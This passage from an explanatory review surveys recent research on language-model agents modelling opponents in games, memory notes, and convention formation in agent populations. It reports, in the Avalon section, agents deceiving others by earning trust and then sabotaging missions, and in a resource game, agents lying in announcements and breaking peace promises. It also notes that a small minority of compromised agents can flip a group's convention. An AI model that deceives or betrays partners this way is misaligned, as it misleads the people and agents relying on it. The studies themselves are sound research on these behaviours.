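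To find out what kind of opponent model might explain these results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves programs. It searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. The simplest good program for people counted how often the opponent had made each move. The ones for the two Gemini models counted how often one move followed another, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table of counts. None of the programs included the opponent's view of the player, which is consistent with the weaker results against opponent programs that adapt. Wang and colleagues call the programs they found hypotheses about the players, since a program can predict a model's moves without working as the model does.

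The newer models seem to do worse on cooperative tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated house, each with private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. One agent might have to move a bowl and make sure that another, who can't see it, knows where it is. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what the others knew. On a hard set of tasks, none of seven frontier models succeeded at any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45.0 per cent of the questions correctly.

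That comparison exaggerates the gap, because one figure requires three successes in a row and the other doesn't. On single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7 per cent of the hard tasks and answered 63.3 per cent of the questions. The gap is still large, but the way the tasks were created probably contributed to it. A coding agent wrote the hard tasks from examples, nine in ten of which earlier models had failed to complete, so the process selected for tasks that are hard to *do*. The questions on these tasks were easier for Gemini-Pro than those on the standard set. On the standard set, it answered 27.5 per cent of the questions and completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks, so it did better at acting than at answering. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both measures.

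Breakdowns in coordination, such as an agent not passing on a fact that a partner needed, caused 93 per cent of the failures that Juneja and colleagues examined. They had already discarded any task that agents couldn't complete when sharing all their information, so the remaining failures weren't due to difficulty handling objects such as doors and bowls.

### Reading beliefs from the network

Asking a model is only one way to find out what it expects, and the Mixtral results show how much its answer depends on the question. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also examined the internals of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B.

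In their simplest game, the model plays repeatedly against an opponent that chooses A or B with fixed odds. As the model reads the prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the list h from one layer at the last point before the model chose its move. They did this for thousands of games in which they had set the opponent's odds themselves, then fitted a linear probe:

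estimated odds = softmax(W·h + b)

W and b are weights that the researchers fit to the known answers, and softmax rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe also works on games not used in the fitting, the activations must contain information about the opponent in a simple form. Sobotka and colleagues call this information an internal belief, by which they mean only the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract. The model may or may not use that estimate.

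The probes were more accurate than the model's own verbal answers in four of five tests, which also included guessing a poker opponent's card and finding the impostor in a word game called The Chameleon. The exception was guessing the secret word in that game, where the researchers had to use a cruder method because they couldn't use an ordinary trained probe.

The probes had an advantage partly because a model can hold information that it fails to put into words, and partly because the researchers had fitted the probe to thousands of correct answers, while the model had to answer without practice. To check how much the probe itself contributed, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear formula directly to the facts in the prompt. This formula predicted the opponent's odds nearly as well as the probe did, since counting past moves is enough to estimate them. For harder quantities,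 such as which of two described types the opponent belonged to, the probe did better than chance but the formula did not, so the network must have computed something about the opponent's type that the prompt didn't state directly.

Verbal answers also improve when models reason first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, were much more accurate. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can probe those two models, so it isn't known whether their activations contain more information than their answers do.

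### Beliefs that stop moving

A good opponent model must also keep updating as evidence arrives. Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. In every round, early or late, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, if the opponent plays A, and by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95, if it plays B.

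The researchers compared the change in the model's belief after each move with the change that Bayes' rule requires. They measured both using the logarithm of the odds, so that equal evidence gives equal steps. In early rounds, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. By the tenth round, the correlation between the actual and required changes had fallen to less than half its starting value, and the steps had become too small. In the poker and word games this happened by the third turn. Verbal beliefs also drifted. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted too, but more slowly.

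In the fifteenth round, a probe could easily recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations, but the moves in between were harder. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test whether this strategy works.

This drift is evidence against the idea that an opponent model steadily improves with longer interaction. Each round gave these agents more evidence, but they made less use of each new piece.

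### What the models left on the table

Sobotka and colleagues' main result is that the model would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games if it had played the best reply to its own internal belief. For Llama 3.1, these replies would have secured 96.2 per cent of the possible improvement in its play. Its actual play covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance from random to perfect play.

The 95 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the comparison used the probabilities the model assigned to A and B, so a model that chose the better action 99 per cent of the time would still count as falling short. The gap remained when the researchers used the model's preferred action instead, and 34.4 per cent is a poor result.

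It is less clear that the models were failing to use their beliefs *about the opponent*. The researchers drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10, so A had an even chance of earning more than B against each of the opponent's two actions. In half of all games, one action is therefore better whatever the opponent does, and the player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. If the models fell short in 95 per cent of all games, they must have fallen short in at least 90 per cent of the games where they didn't need to model the opponent.

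Much of the gap may therefore come from trouble comparing payoffs, or even from a simple bias toward one option's label. Llama 3.1 favored the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply to its internal belief, but when B was the best reply, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Reversing the order of the options didn't help, because the preference followed the letter.

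Two experiments tested the link from belief to action more directly. In the first, the researchers added the probe's weights to the activations, pushing the model towards a different belief about the opponent. In the simple games, its play moved in the expected direction about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The internal belief therefore has some influence, but not much. In the second, they wrote the internal belief into the prompt. The models changed their play considerably, but didn't consistently earn more.

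GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026, did far better even without reasoning in writing. Playing the best reply to its stated beliefs would have improved its result in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. Larger games less often have an action that is best whatever the opponent does, so the remaining gap between the model's stated beliefs and its play is larger where opponent modelling matters more.

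### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in a newer and larger model, GPT-5.4. In their game of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. The opponents are programs that model the player at increasing depth. The simplest program estimates how often the player chooses each place. The next models a player who does that, and the deepest program used in most tests goes one level further.

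The researchers could read each program's true expectations, so they could test separately whether a model can infer what an opponent expects and whether it can use that information. They tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. Using its own estimate of the opponent's expectations, it chose the better action 36 times (66.7 per cent). When the researchers replaced that estimate with the program's true expectations, it did so 52 times (96.3 per cent), and the error in its forecasts of the opponent's move fell to about a third of what it had been.

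Beliefs taken from other matches led GPT-5.4 to much worse choices than the true ones did, so it was responding to the content of the belief. It may not have needed deep reasoning to do so. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could account for the improvement, such as hiding on the right when the seeker expects the hider to be on the left.

The difficulty was working out the opponent's belief from the history of play. GPT-5.4's reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent, as noted in the poker discussion. In a larger set of 24 matches, asking for such a report first didn't reliably improve the forecast. The error was 0.059 with the report and 0.064 without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.4's own notes didn't reliably help either, but that finding comes from only six matches.

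The history contained the information needed for the prediction. A predictor trained on other matches against the same kinds of program reached an error of 0.019 from the same records. Its training makes the comparison unfair, but the result shows that the task was possible. GPT-5.4 could also do the arithmetic. When the researchers gave it the exact rules the opponents used to update their beliefs, it calculated the next probability almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases.

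So different models fail at different steps. Llama-3 chose badly even when it was given the opponent's next move. GPT-5.4 used correct beliefs well but couldn't reliably form them. Smaller models still have Llama-3's problem. In one set of games, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B had to write down the opponent's next move, then the best reply and then its own action. As the seeker, its "best reply" fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, fewer than a coin toss would have produced. In a small test, GPT-5.4's choices fitted its predictions every time.

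### Nine points for writing it down

One result counts against the view that predictions and actions are disconnected. In live matches of 50 rounds against the deepest program, Xie and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-5.4, both with extended reasoning switched off. One version gave only its move, while the other first wrote an estimate of the opponent's strategy, a prediction of its next move and the best reply. As the hider, the second version earned 9.0 more points per match (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). Replacing a loss with a win adds 2 points, so this gain equals four or five more wins per match.

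The model did better when it wrote down its predictions, which is some evidence that they influenced its moves. But the improvement may have come from the writing itself. Writing anything before a move gives a language model more steps in which to compute, and the experiment didn't test the model writing an equal amount about something irrelevant. As the seeker, the model gained only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Weaker models sometimes did much worse with the same format. Against a program that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, Qwen2.5-32B did about 27 points worse as the seeker and 32 points worse as the hider.

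Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good play showed that better play didn't require better predictions either. With only two places to choose from, a forecast of 51 per cent and one of 99 per cent lead to the same move. A player can therefore win with very inaccurate probabilities, as long as they are on the right side of one half.

### Are the tests unfair to the models?

One objection to this evidence is that the researchers tested weak models. That is a fair objection to the rock-paper-scissors results from Llama-2, and the records of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 largely support it. But size alone doesn't solve the problem. As the seeker against the deepest hide-and-seek program, Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match with 3 billion parameters and 13.0 with 72 billion. A player choosing by coin toss would have broken even on average, so the larger model did worse than random, and the program must have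 found something predictable in its play.

A second complaint is that the tests forced models to answer with a single letter. Deployed agents usually reason in writing before they act, which removes some of the crudest errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped favoring particular letters when they could use a scratchpad. Sobotka and colleagues report that Claude's reasoning included explicit beliefs about the opponent's strategy. If an agent's beliefs affect its actions only through written reasoning, a one-letter test can't detect that effect because it prevents the reasoning.

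Reasoning helps much less when the opponent is also adapting. Gemma 4, a Google model, used extended thinking as the hider and earned 43.9 points out of a possible 50 against the program that simply repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Against the deepest program, which models its opponent, it lost 1.8 points, about the same result as choosing at random. GPT-OSS 20B didn't steadily improve against that program either when asked to reason for longer.

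Critics can also object that the opponents are artificial. Real players don't keep playing rock for a hundred rounds, and a sensible player might suspect a trap. An even mix of moves is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, meaning that no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this is the right standard when every player is a near-perfect strategist. Against people and imperfect agents, it gives up any gain from knowing how they play. The researchers chose strange partners deliberately, because two language models playing each other tend to produce the kind of play already described in their training data.

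The objection is stronger when a model succeeds. Programs with fixed rules are easier to study than people, but a model that beats them hasn't shown that it can follow a colleague's changing goals. The household tasks are closer to real work, and models struggled there too. But these tasks measure teamwork as a whole, so it's harder to tell which step failed.

Fine-tuning is another possible solution, and Riemer and colleagues agree that a model trained on these games would soon master them. But most deployed assistants don't update their weights for each user, so they have to adapt to a new person or agent from the conversation alone.

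### What a convincing demonstration would measure

A test of opponent modelling should collect a prediction and an action from the same agent in the same round. The regret then splits into two parts:

actual regret = regret from acting on the predictions + the remainder

For Llama-2 70B, this is 0.971 = 0.048 + 0.923, so nearly all the loss came after the prediction. For the distilled DeepSeek model, it is 0.074 = 0.544 − 0.470. The negative remainder means the model can't have based its play on its stated predictions, so the experimenter needs a better way to find out what the model expected. The experimenter couldn't learn this from the accuracy or the regret alone.

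The predictions should also be more accurate than simple alternatives on the same rounds, such as a constant guess or a count of past moves. GPT-5.4's belief reports failed this test, and the poker agents' labels for one another didn't clearly pass it.

The choice of opponents matters as much as the scoring. Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring how much an agent loses by playing the best reply to the wrong partner. In rock-paper-scissors against three players who each always make a different move, the average loss is 1 point a round when the experimenter draws both the assumed partner and the real one at random. If the average loss in a game is close to zero, one policy works against every opponent, and the experimenter can't tell from the results whether an agent has adapted.

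Xie and colleagues add a harder requirement, that a player who models the opponent and a player who merely reacts to patterns should choose different moves. This can happen in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one opponent always plays whatever beats the agent's previous move, and another repeats paper, rock, scissors in a fixed cycle. An agent that repeats scissors, paper, rock can beat either opponent every round, and the two records of play are identical. Now the experimenter overrides one of the agent's moves, making it play rock when it would have played scissors. The cycling opponent still plays rock next, but the reactive one plays paper. If an opening stretch of varied moves has already shown the agent which opponent it faces, it should play paper against the cycling opponent and scissors against the reactive one. An agent that just continues the recent sequence will play paper against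 both.

Finally, the experimenter should change what the agent believes and see whether its action changes accordingly. Replacing a true belief with one from another match changed GPT-5.4's actions, but only on recorded histories, where a bad choice has no consequences for later rounds. In a live match, the agent's own moves affect what evidence it gets and how an adaptive opponent responds. Xie and colleagues ran live matches and also tested forecasts and supplied beliefs, but in separate experiments with different settings. They haven't yet shown a model forming an accurate belief about an adaptive opponent during live play and earning more because of it.

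## What memory of past encounters changes

An agent loses what it has worked out about an opponent when the match ends, unless the harness saves it. Lin and Hou found that their poker agents described their opponents only at tables with a notes file, and concluded that memory creates the ability to model others. But memory might only supply facts to an ability the model already has, or put into writing what the agent would have worked out anyway.

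### How a note reaches a later decision

A note has no effect until the harness puts it back into the context. In Poker Arena, Singla and colleagues gave each agent a notebook, and the harness pasted the whole notebook (up to 16,000 characters) into the prompt before every decision.

In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held the ace and queen of hearts and faced a raise from Grok 4. Claude had noted that Grok folded to further raises. Claude raised, Grok folded, and Claude went on to win the decisive pot of its best session. Singla and colleagues present this as memory working as intended. But Claude also cited the harness's running statistics, which showed that Grok was playing very few hands, so Claude might have raised without the note.

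When an agent has more notes than fit in the prompt, the harness selects some, usually those most similar to the current situation. Supplying more notes doesn't always help. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) varied how many past records an agent received before each task in a simulated household. The agent succeeded in 86.0 per cent of tasks with one record, 96.0 per cent with five and 91.3 per cent with ten.

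### Wrong, stale and self-confirming notes

Notes can be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave a coding model 30 tasks involving simulated apps. It completed 23 per cent of them without notes, 40 per cent with useful notes and 20 per cent with notes that contained incorrect rules. The difference between having wrong notes and having none is about one task, so the test is stronger evidence that good notes help than that bad ones hurt.

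Notes can also become outdated. Suppose an agent's notes record 100 bluffs against an opponent who folded to 60 of them. At the stakes used earlier (50 chips bet into a pot of 100), a bluff is profitable if the opponent folds more than a third of the time. If the opponent now folds only 20 per cent of the time, each bluff loses 20 chips on average. An agent that weighs old and new hands equally would have to bluff another 200 times, losing about 4,000 chips, before its estimate of the folding rate fell to one third. If the notes had covered only ten bluffs and six folds, 20 more bluffs would have been enough. A typical written note, such as "folds to aggression", gives neither a count nor a date, so the model has no basis for deciding how much to rely on it.

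Self-confirming notes are harder to catch because the evidence seems to support them. Suppose an agent has noted that an opponent defects, when the opponent actually plays tit-for-tat. The agent defects in the opening round to protect itself, the opponent copies the move, and the agent records another defection. Both players then earn 1 point a round instead of 3, and every round adds support for the note. A poker agent that has noted that a player "never folds" may stop bluffing that player, and so never find out whether the note is true.

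An agent may relearn a bad rule after the rule is deleted from its memory. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent acts on a bad rule, the harness stores a record of what it did, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar cycle without written rules, in which an agent copies an error from a stored example and its attempt is then stored as another example.

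Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing which notes an agent had been reading when it produced the records behind a new note. In most of six settings, new notes were more often harmful if they descended from a harmful one, by up to 55 percentage points. However, a note counted as harmful if the agent did at least 5 points worse on the tasks where it retrieved that note, so some notes may have been counted as harmful only because they come up more often in hard tasks.

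Better evidence comes from a direct comparison between agents that stored their written lessons for reuse and agents that wrote new lessons from the raw records when needed, then discarded them after the task. The agents that discarded their lessons did better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. None of these tasks involved another agent. Lessons about opponents could well become outdated faster, since opponents, unlike household objects, can adapt to the player.

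### Longer records, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The agents had no notes, and the researchers varied how many of the most recent rounds they could see, from 0 to 80. A little memory often increased cooperation a great deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7 per cent of the time with no history, and always when it could see one round.

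Longer records often reduced cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when given a record of two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but only 20.6 per cent when given 80. An 80-round record keeps each defection and act of retaliation in the prompt long after a two-round record would have dropped it.

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but that count makes the effect look more uniform than it was. The 18 include every combination in which cooperation didn't stay at 95 per cent or higher, and for Mistral-7B in a trust game, it fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent.

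To separate the effect of length from that of content, one experiment kept the trust-game record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. The models behaved differently because the content of the record had changed, even though the new content was false. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory only reveals a judgement the models had already made.

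Cooperation also depends on whether a model reasons about the record in writing before it decides. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time in one game when it reasoned first, and 100 per cent of the time when it gave only its decision. Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model, so this is an extreme case, but removing the reasoning generally made the decline in cooperation smaller.

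### Reputations in a game of hidden roles

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies memory that lasts from one game to the next, using The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete three of five missions, and two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to stop them. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, which the players discuss and vote on. An evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide it, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

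All the agents ran on GPT-5.1 and played 188 games. The same five agents played 50 games in a row with memory. Another 60 games, with five to ten players, were played with memory, and 60 matching games without it. The last 18 varied how much the model reasoned before acting. After each game with memory, the harness revealed every role, and the agents wrote observations about one another that they could read in later games.

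In the 50-game series, the players' reputations depended on their roles. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and 1. But the agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, and they would be unlikely to call a known saboteur straightforward. The descriptions may therefore reflect hindsight more than an ability to infer Bob's or Alice's role during play.

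Players with better reputations were also chosen for missions more often. By game 20, Alice and Diana had collected the most positive descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the later games, Alice and Diana got 150 places on approved teams, 46 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was 38 per cent when Ellawela left out leaders who picked themselves.

This result comes from four players in one series, so reputation may not be the cause. The names never changed, for instance, so a model might favour Alice because her name comes first in a list. The ten five-player games without memory could help check this.

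Even if reputation caused the difference, it may have been a poor guide. The harness drew new roles at random for every game, so a player's past role did not predict its next one. A reputation helps only if it describes how a player behaves in each role, and these players were all the same model, so they may have differed little in that respect. The agents partly recognised the danger. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

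The prompt after each game asked the agents for an observation about every other player's "playstyle or patterns", so they were following instructions when they recorded reputations, although Ellawela writes that reputations emerged "organically". Nobody told them to bring up old games when choosing a team, yet they did so 105 times in the 50-game series. Those remarks are better evidence of an effect of memory than the notes are.

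Memory didn't clearly change who won. Across the matched games, the evil side won 40 of 60 with memory and 48 of 60 without. Memory may have helped the good players, who start with less information, but a gap this size could easily be chance.

The study's other main result concerns a form of deception in which evil players earn trust by letting an early mission succeed, then sabotage a later one. They did this in 75 per cent of games at medium or high reasoning effort (9 of 12), against 36 per cent at low effort (27 of 76). Most of those 76 games came from other parts of the study, and it never happened in the effort experiment's own six low-effort games. This suggests that more reasoning helps an agent delay a betrayal, but it is little evidence about the effect of memory, which was present at every effort level in that experiment. The prompt had also told evil players to deceive the others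 "while appearing trustworthy".

### The paired memory test in Poker Arena

Every agent in Poker Arena's main series of 1,000 hands could keep notes, so the series can't show how much notes help. The small paired test described earlier is more useful. In its main results, old notes raised GPT-5.4's average by 114.6 chips a session, but lowered Kimi K2's by 109.4 and Claude Opus 4.6's by 42.5.

None of these changes is statistically significant, and nearly half of Kimi's change came from a single session. If GPT-5.4's true gain is as large as it looks, a test with about 30 sessions would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

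Singla and colleagues suggest that Kimi relies too heavily on old notes. In Bayesian terms, it would be giving its prior too much weight, like an agent in the bluffing example that treats ten old hands as if they were a hundred. But they didn't measure how quickly any model revised its estimates. Switching an opponent's strategy partway through a session would test their suggestion directly.

A more basic problem is that the paper contradicts itself about which sessions had notes. According to the description of the memory system and the main results, condition A had them. But the table of individual sessions labels A "no memory" and B "with memory", and the account of how the experiment ran agrees with the table. If the table is right, the effects would be reversed for all three models, so notes would have helped Kimi and Claude and hurt GPT-5.4. There would then be no sign that Kimi over-trusted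 its notes, and the earlier point that two of three models did worse with notes would be wrong.

The models differ whichever way the two conditions are labelled. In nine of the ten sessions, moving from B to A helped GPT-5.4 more than Kimi. This is some evidence that the same kind of memory affects models differently, although if the two played at the same table, one model's gain could partly be the other's loss.

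### A record of who told the truth

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a memory that they didn't write themselves. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini each managed industry and an army, and could attack one neighbour per turn. Their industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The prompt included the false claim that green industry could restore it. Agents could also announce whom they planned to attack next.

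Bhandary and colleagues separately varied whether the prompt permitted lying and whether it showed how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of announcements were false, compared with 65 per cent with permission. But the researchers counted any mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie, even if an agent had threatened a neighbour and then changed its plan because the situation changed. The 44 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the agents meant to deceive. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements.

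The truthfulness record left the overall rate of lying about the same but made those broken promises rarer. It also went with better outcomes:

| | Biosphere left, no record | Biosphere left, with record |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% |

The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero, while the number of attacks barely changed.

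A record like this can help an agent decide whom to believe. It can also suggest to the agent that others see its own record, which gives it a reason to keep its word. The fall in broken promises fits this second effect, which doesn't require a better model of anyone else. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing each agent its neighbours' records while telling it that nobody can see its record.

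Information about a partner's reputation doesn't reliably make language models cooperate. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, it was significantly less effective than repeated play with the same partner, and a more detailed record did slightly worse than a simpler one. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They apparently used relevant information badly, as we'd expect if memory gives models data but not the skill to interpret it.

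### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have agents meet the same opponents in several separate matches and vary only what carries over between them. The opponents should be programs with known habits, so that the experimenter can score predictions and earnings separately. Alongside agents that keep their own notes and agents that start each match with nothing, it needs these conditions:

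| What carries over | If memory creates the ability | If memory supplies data | If memory only makes the ability visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the agent writes about its opponent and the harness deletes the text (reflection without storage) | Poor descriptions and poor play | Good descriptions, but no head start in the next match | Same play as with notes |
| The raw record of moves: the agent writes nothing (storage without reflection) | Little gain over starting with nothing | About as good as the agent's own notes | Same play as with notes |
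| Another agent's notes about a different opponent, under the current opponent's name | Worse play | Worse play | Same play as with notes |

Lin and Hou suggest a version of the first condition, in which agents reflect but don't keep what they write. The truthfulness record in the sustainability game resembles the second, and it seems to have changed behaviour.

Earlier studies have tried similar swaps. Liu and colleagues changed their agents' behaviour by inventing a friendlier past for them. GPT-5.4 made worse choices when Xie and colleagues gave it beliefs from other matches. In their separate test of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the same kind of swap changed only 10.3 per cent of decisions. The result may therefore differ between models, so the experiment would need to include several.

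Another useful test would be to give an agent a different agent's notes about the *same* opponent. If those help as much as its own, the benefit comes from the information in the notes, and writing them adds nothing.

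## Whether group behaviour follows from individual behaviour

It isn't safe to assume that a group's behaviour follows from that of its members, so testing one agent thoroughly may not be enough to work out what a thousand will do. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained came to cooperate after each had learned to extort, which would be hard to guess from watching one extorter. But much of the evidence on groups of language models shows only that group behaviour is hard to guess from individual behaviour, not that it is impossible to predict.

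### How a convention spreads

In the naming game, a population has to settle on one word without a vote or a leader. At each step, a computer picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, but agents earn nothing for agreement across the whole population. Each agent then sees its partner's choice and adds the encounter to a short memory.

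In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play this game, usually with ten letters as the words. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

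The researchers measured what a single Llama 3.1 agent does in a version with only two words, Q and M, which is small enough to follow by hand. After a match, the agent repeats its word 99.4 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, it switches to its partner's word 97.3 per cent of the time. These habits favour neither word. If one agent plays Q and the other plays M, they swap words, and the population still has as many Qs as Ms.

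The balance breaks at the third encounter. By then an agent has one of eight likely histories, all about equally common. The table shows each history beside its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. The agent's own word comes first in each pair.

| History | Plays M next | Mirror image | Plays Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% | M–Q, then Q–M | 15.2% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
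| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

An even-handed agent would have the same figure on both sides of each row. This one favours M, mostly in the top row, where it has failed twice. Across all eight histories, it plays M 56.3 per cent of the time.

A lead like this can grow by itself. Suppose, as a simplification, that every agent now plays whichever word most of its last three partners used. If M's share is p, its share in the next round is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). M's share then rises from 56.3 per cent to 59.4, 63.9, 70.4, 78.9, 88.5, 96.3 and 99.6 per cent over seven rounds. A large population that started at exactly 50 per cent would stay there, but in a small population one word would soon gain a lead by chance.

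In the real experiment, with ten letters, three of the four models reached a shared convention by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. The groups of 200 did so at a similar speed once the researchers allowed for their size.

A simple mathematical model of the naming game, published in 2006, follows much the same curve, even though the model includes no knowledge of language. Known theory therefore predicts that a convention will form, but it is harder to predict which one.

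### Biases that one agent doesn't show

Sometimes group behaviour is easy to predict from a single agent. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with any others.

When the choice was between the letters Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice, yet their groups favoured one letter over the other. The tests could have missed a small preference, and in the simple model even a small one decides the outcome once the population is large enough. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first choices, and the test can't rule out a real preference of that size. But its second choices leaned slightly the other way, at 48.7 per cent for M, so the 56.3 per cent choosing M at the third encounter can't be explained as steady growth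 of a first-choice bias.

The sceptic's explanation cannot account for groups that settle on the word their members disfavoured. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports several such reversals in a follow-up covering eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Groups from different models could also settle on different words even when their agents started with almost identical preferences. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

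Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" was 59.9 per cent for three agents, 72.0 per cent for ten, 98.1 per cent for a hundred and practically 100 per cent for a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, argues in a statement from the university that testing a single group size is therefore not enough either.

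So far this looks like a clear case of a group doing what no test of its members could predict. The method Flint and colleagues used shows otherwise. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 different memory states. The researchers gave the model a prompt for each one and recorded the probability of each word. They ran their simulations from this table instead of calling the model at every step, and checked that the results closely matched groups of real language-model agents. For very large groups they needed only an equation:

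dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts agents entering it. The shares stop changing once all agents agree on either word. If agreement on one word is unstable, a few stray choices are enough to push the population away from it. If both agreements are stable, the starting mix of memory states determines which word the population settles on.

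Every number in that table describes a single agent, so the group's behaviour did follow from individual behaviour, if "individual behaviour" includes how the agent responds to each history it might encounter. It didn't follow from the agent's first choice, which is all an ordinary bias test measures. Flint and colleagues are right that collective bias doesn't simply reflect individual preferences, but their theory consists of individual responses plus a rule for who meets whom.

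Such a table soon becomes impractical. With ten words instead of two, five encounters can produce ten billion different full memories. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Bias still grew with group size, but they haven't established whether reversals occur in that version. All their groups consisted of copies of one model. There is no list of possible histories to test for open-ended work, such as that of the isolated OpenAI agents whose organisation in July 2026 nobody had planned.

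### How many stubborn agents it takes

Once a population agrees on a word, it tends to keep using it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this agreement was by adding a committed minority of agents that always played the other word. The rest of the population switched to that word if the minority exceeded a certain number, but smaller minorities had little lasting effect.

Theoretical models had predicted a tipping point between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, and an experiment with people had found one at about 25 per cent. For the language models, it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. The low figure represents one agent in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, and the high figure represents about 16 in a population of 24 Llama 2 agents, which is a majority. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five and the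 researchers applied a different time limit.

As the bias results would suggest, it takes more committed agents to overturn the word that groups favour than to overturn the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started with full agreement on the less favoured word abandoned it without any committed agents. But no one could have predicted the size of the effect from earlier theory or from the experiment with people. A developer who assumed that a convention would change only if a quarter of the agents were compromised could be badly wrong.

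### A thousand agents and a magnet

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes an experiment that lacked even the small reward used in the naming game. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *Science Advances*. That paper had circulated since 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and it uses models from 2023 and 2024.

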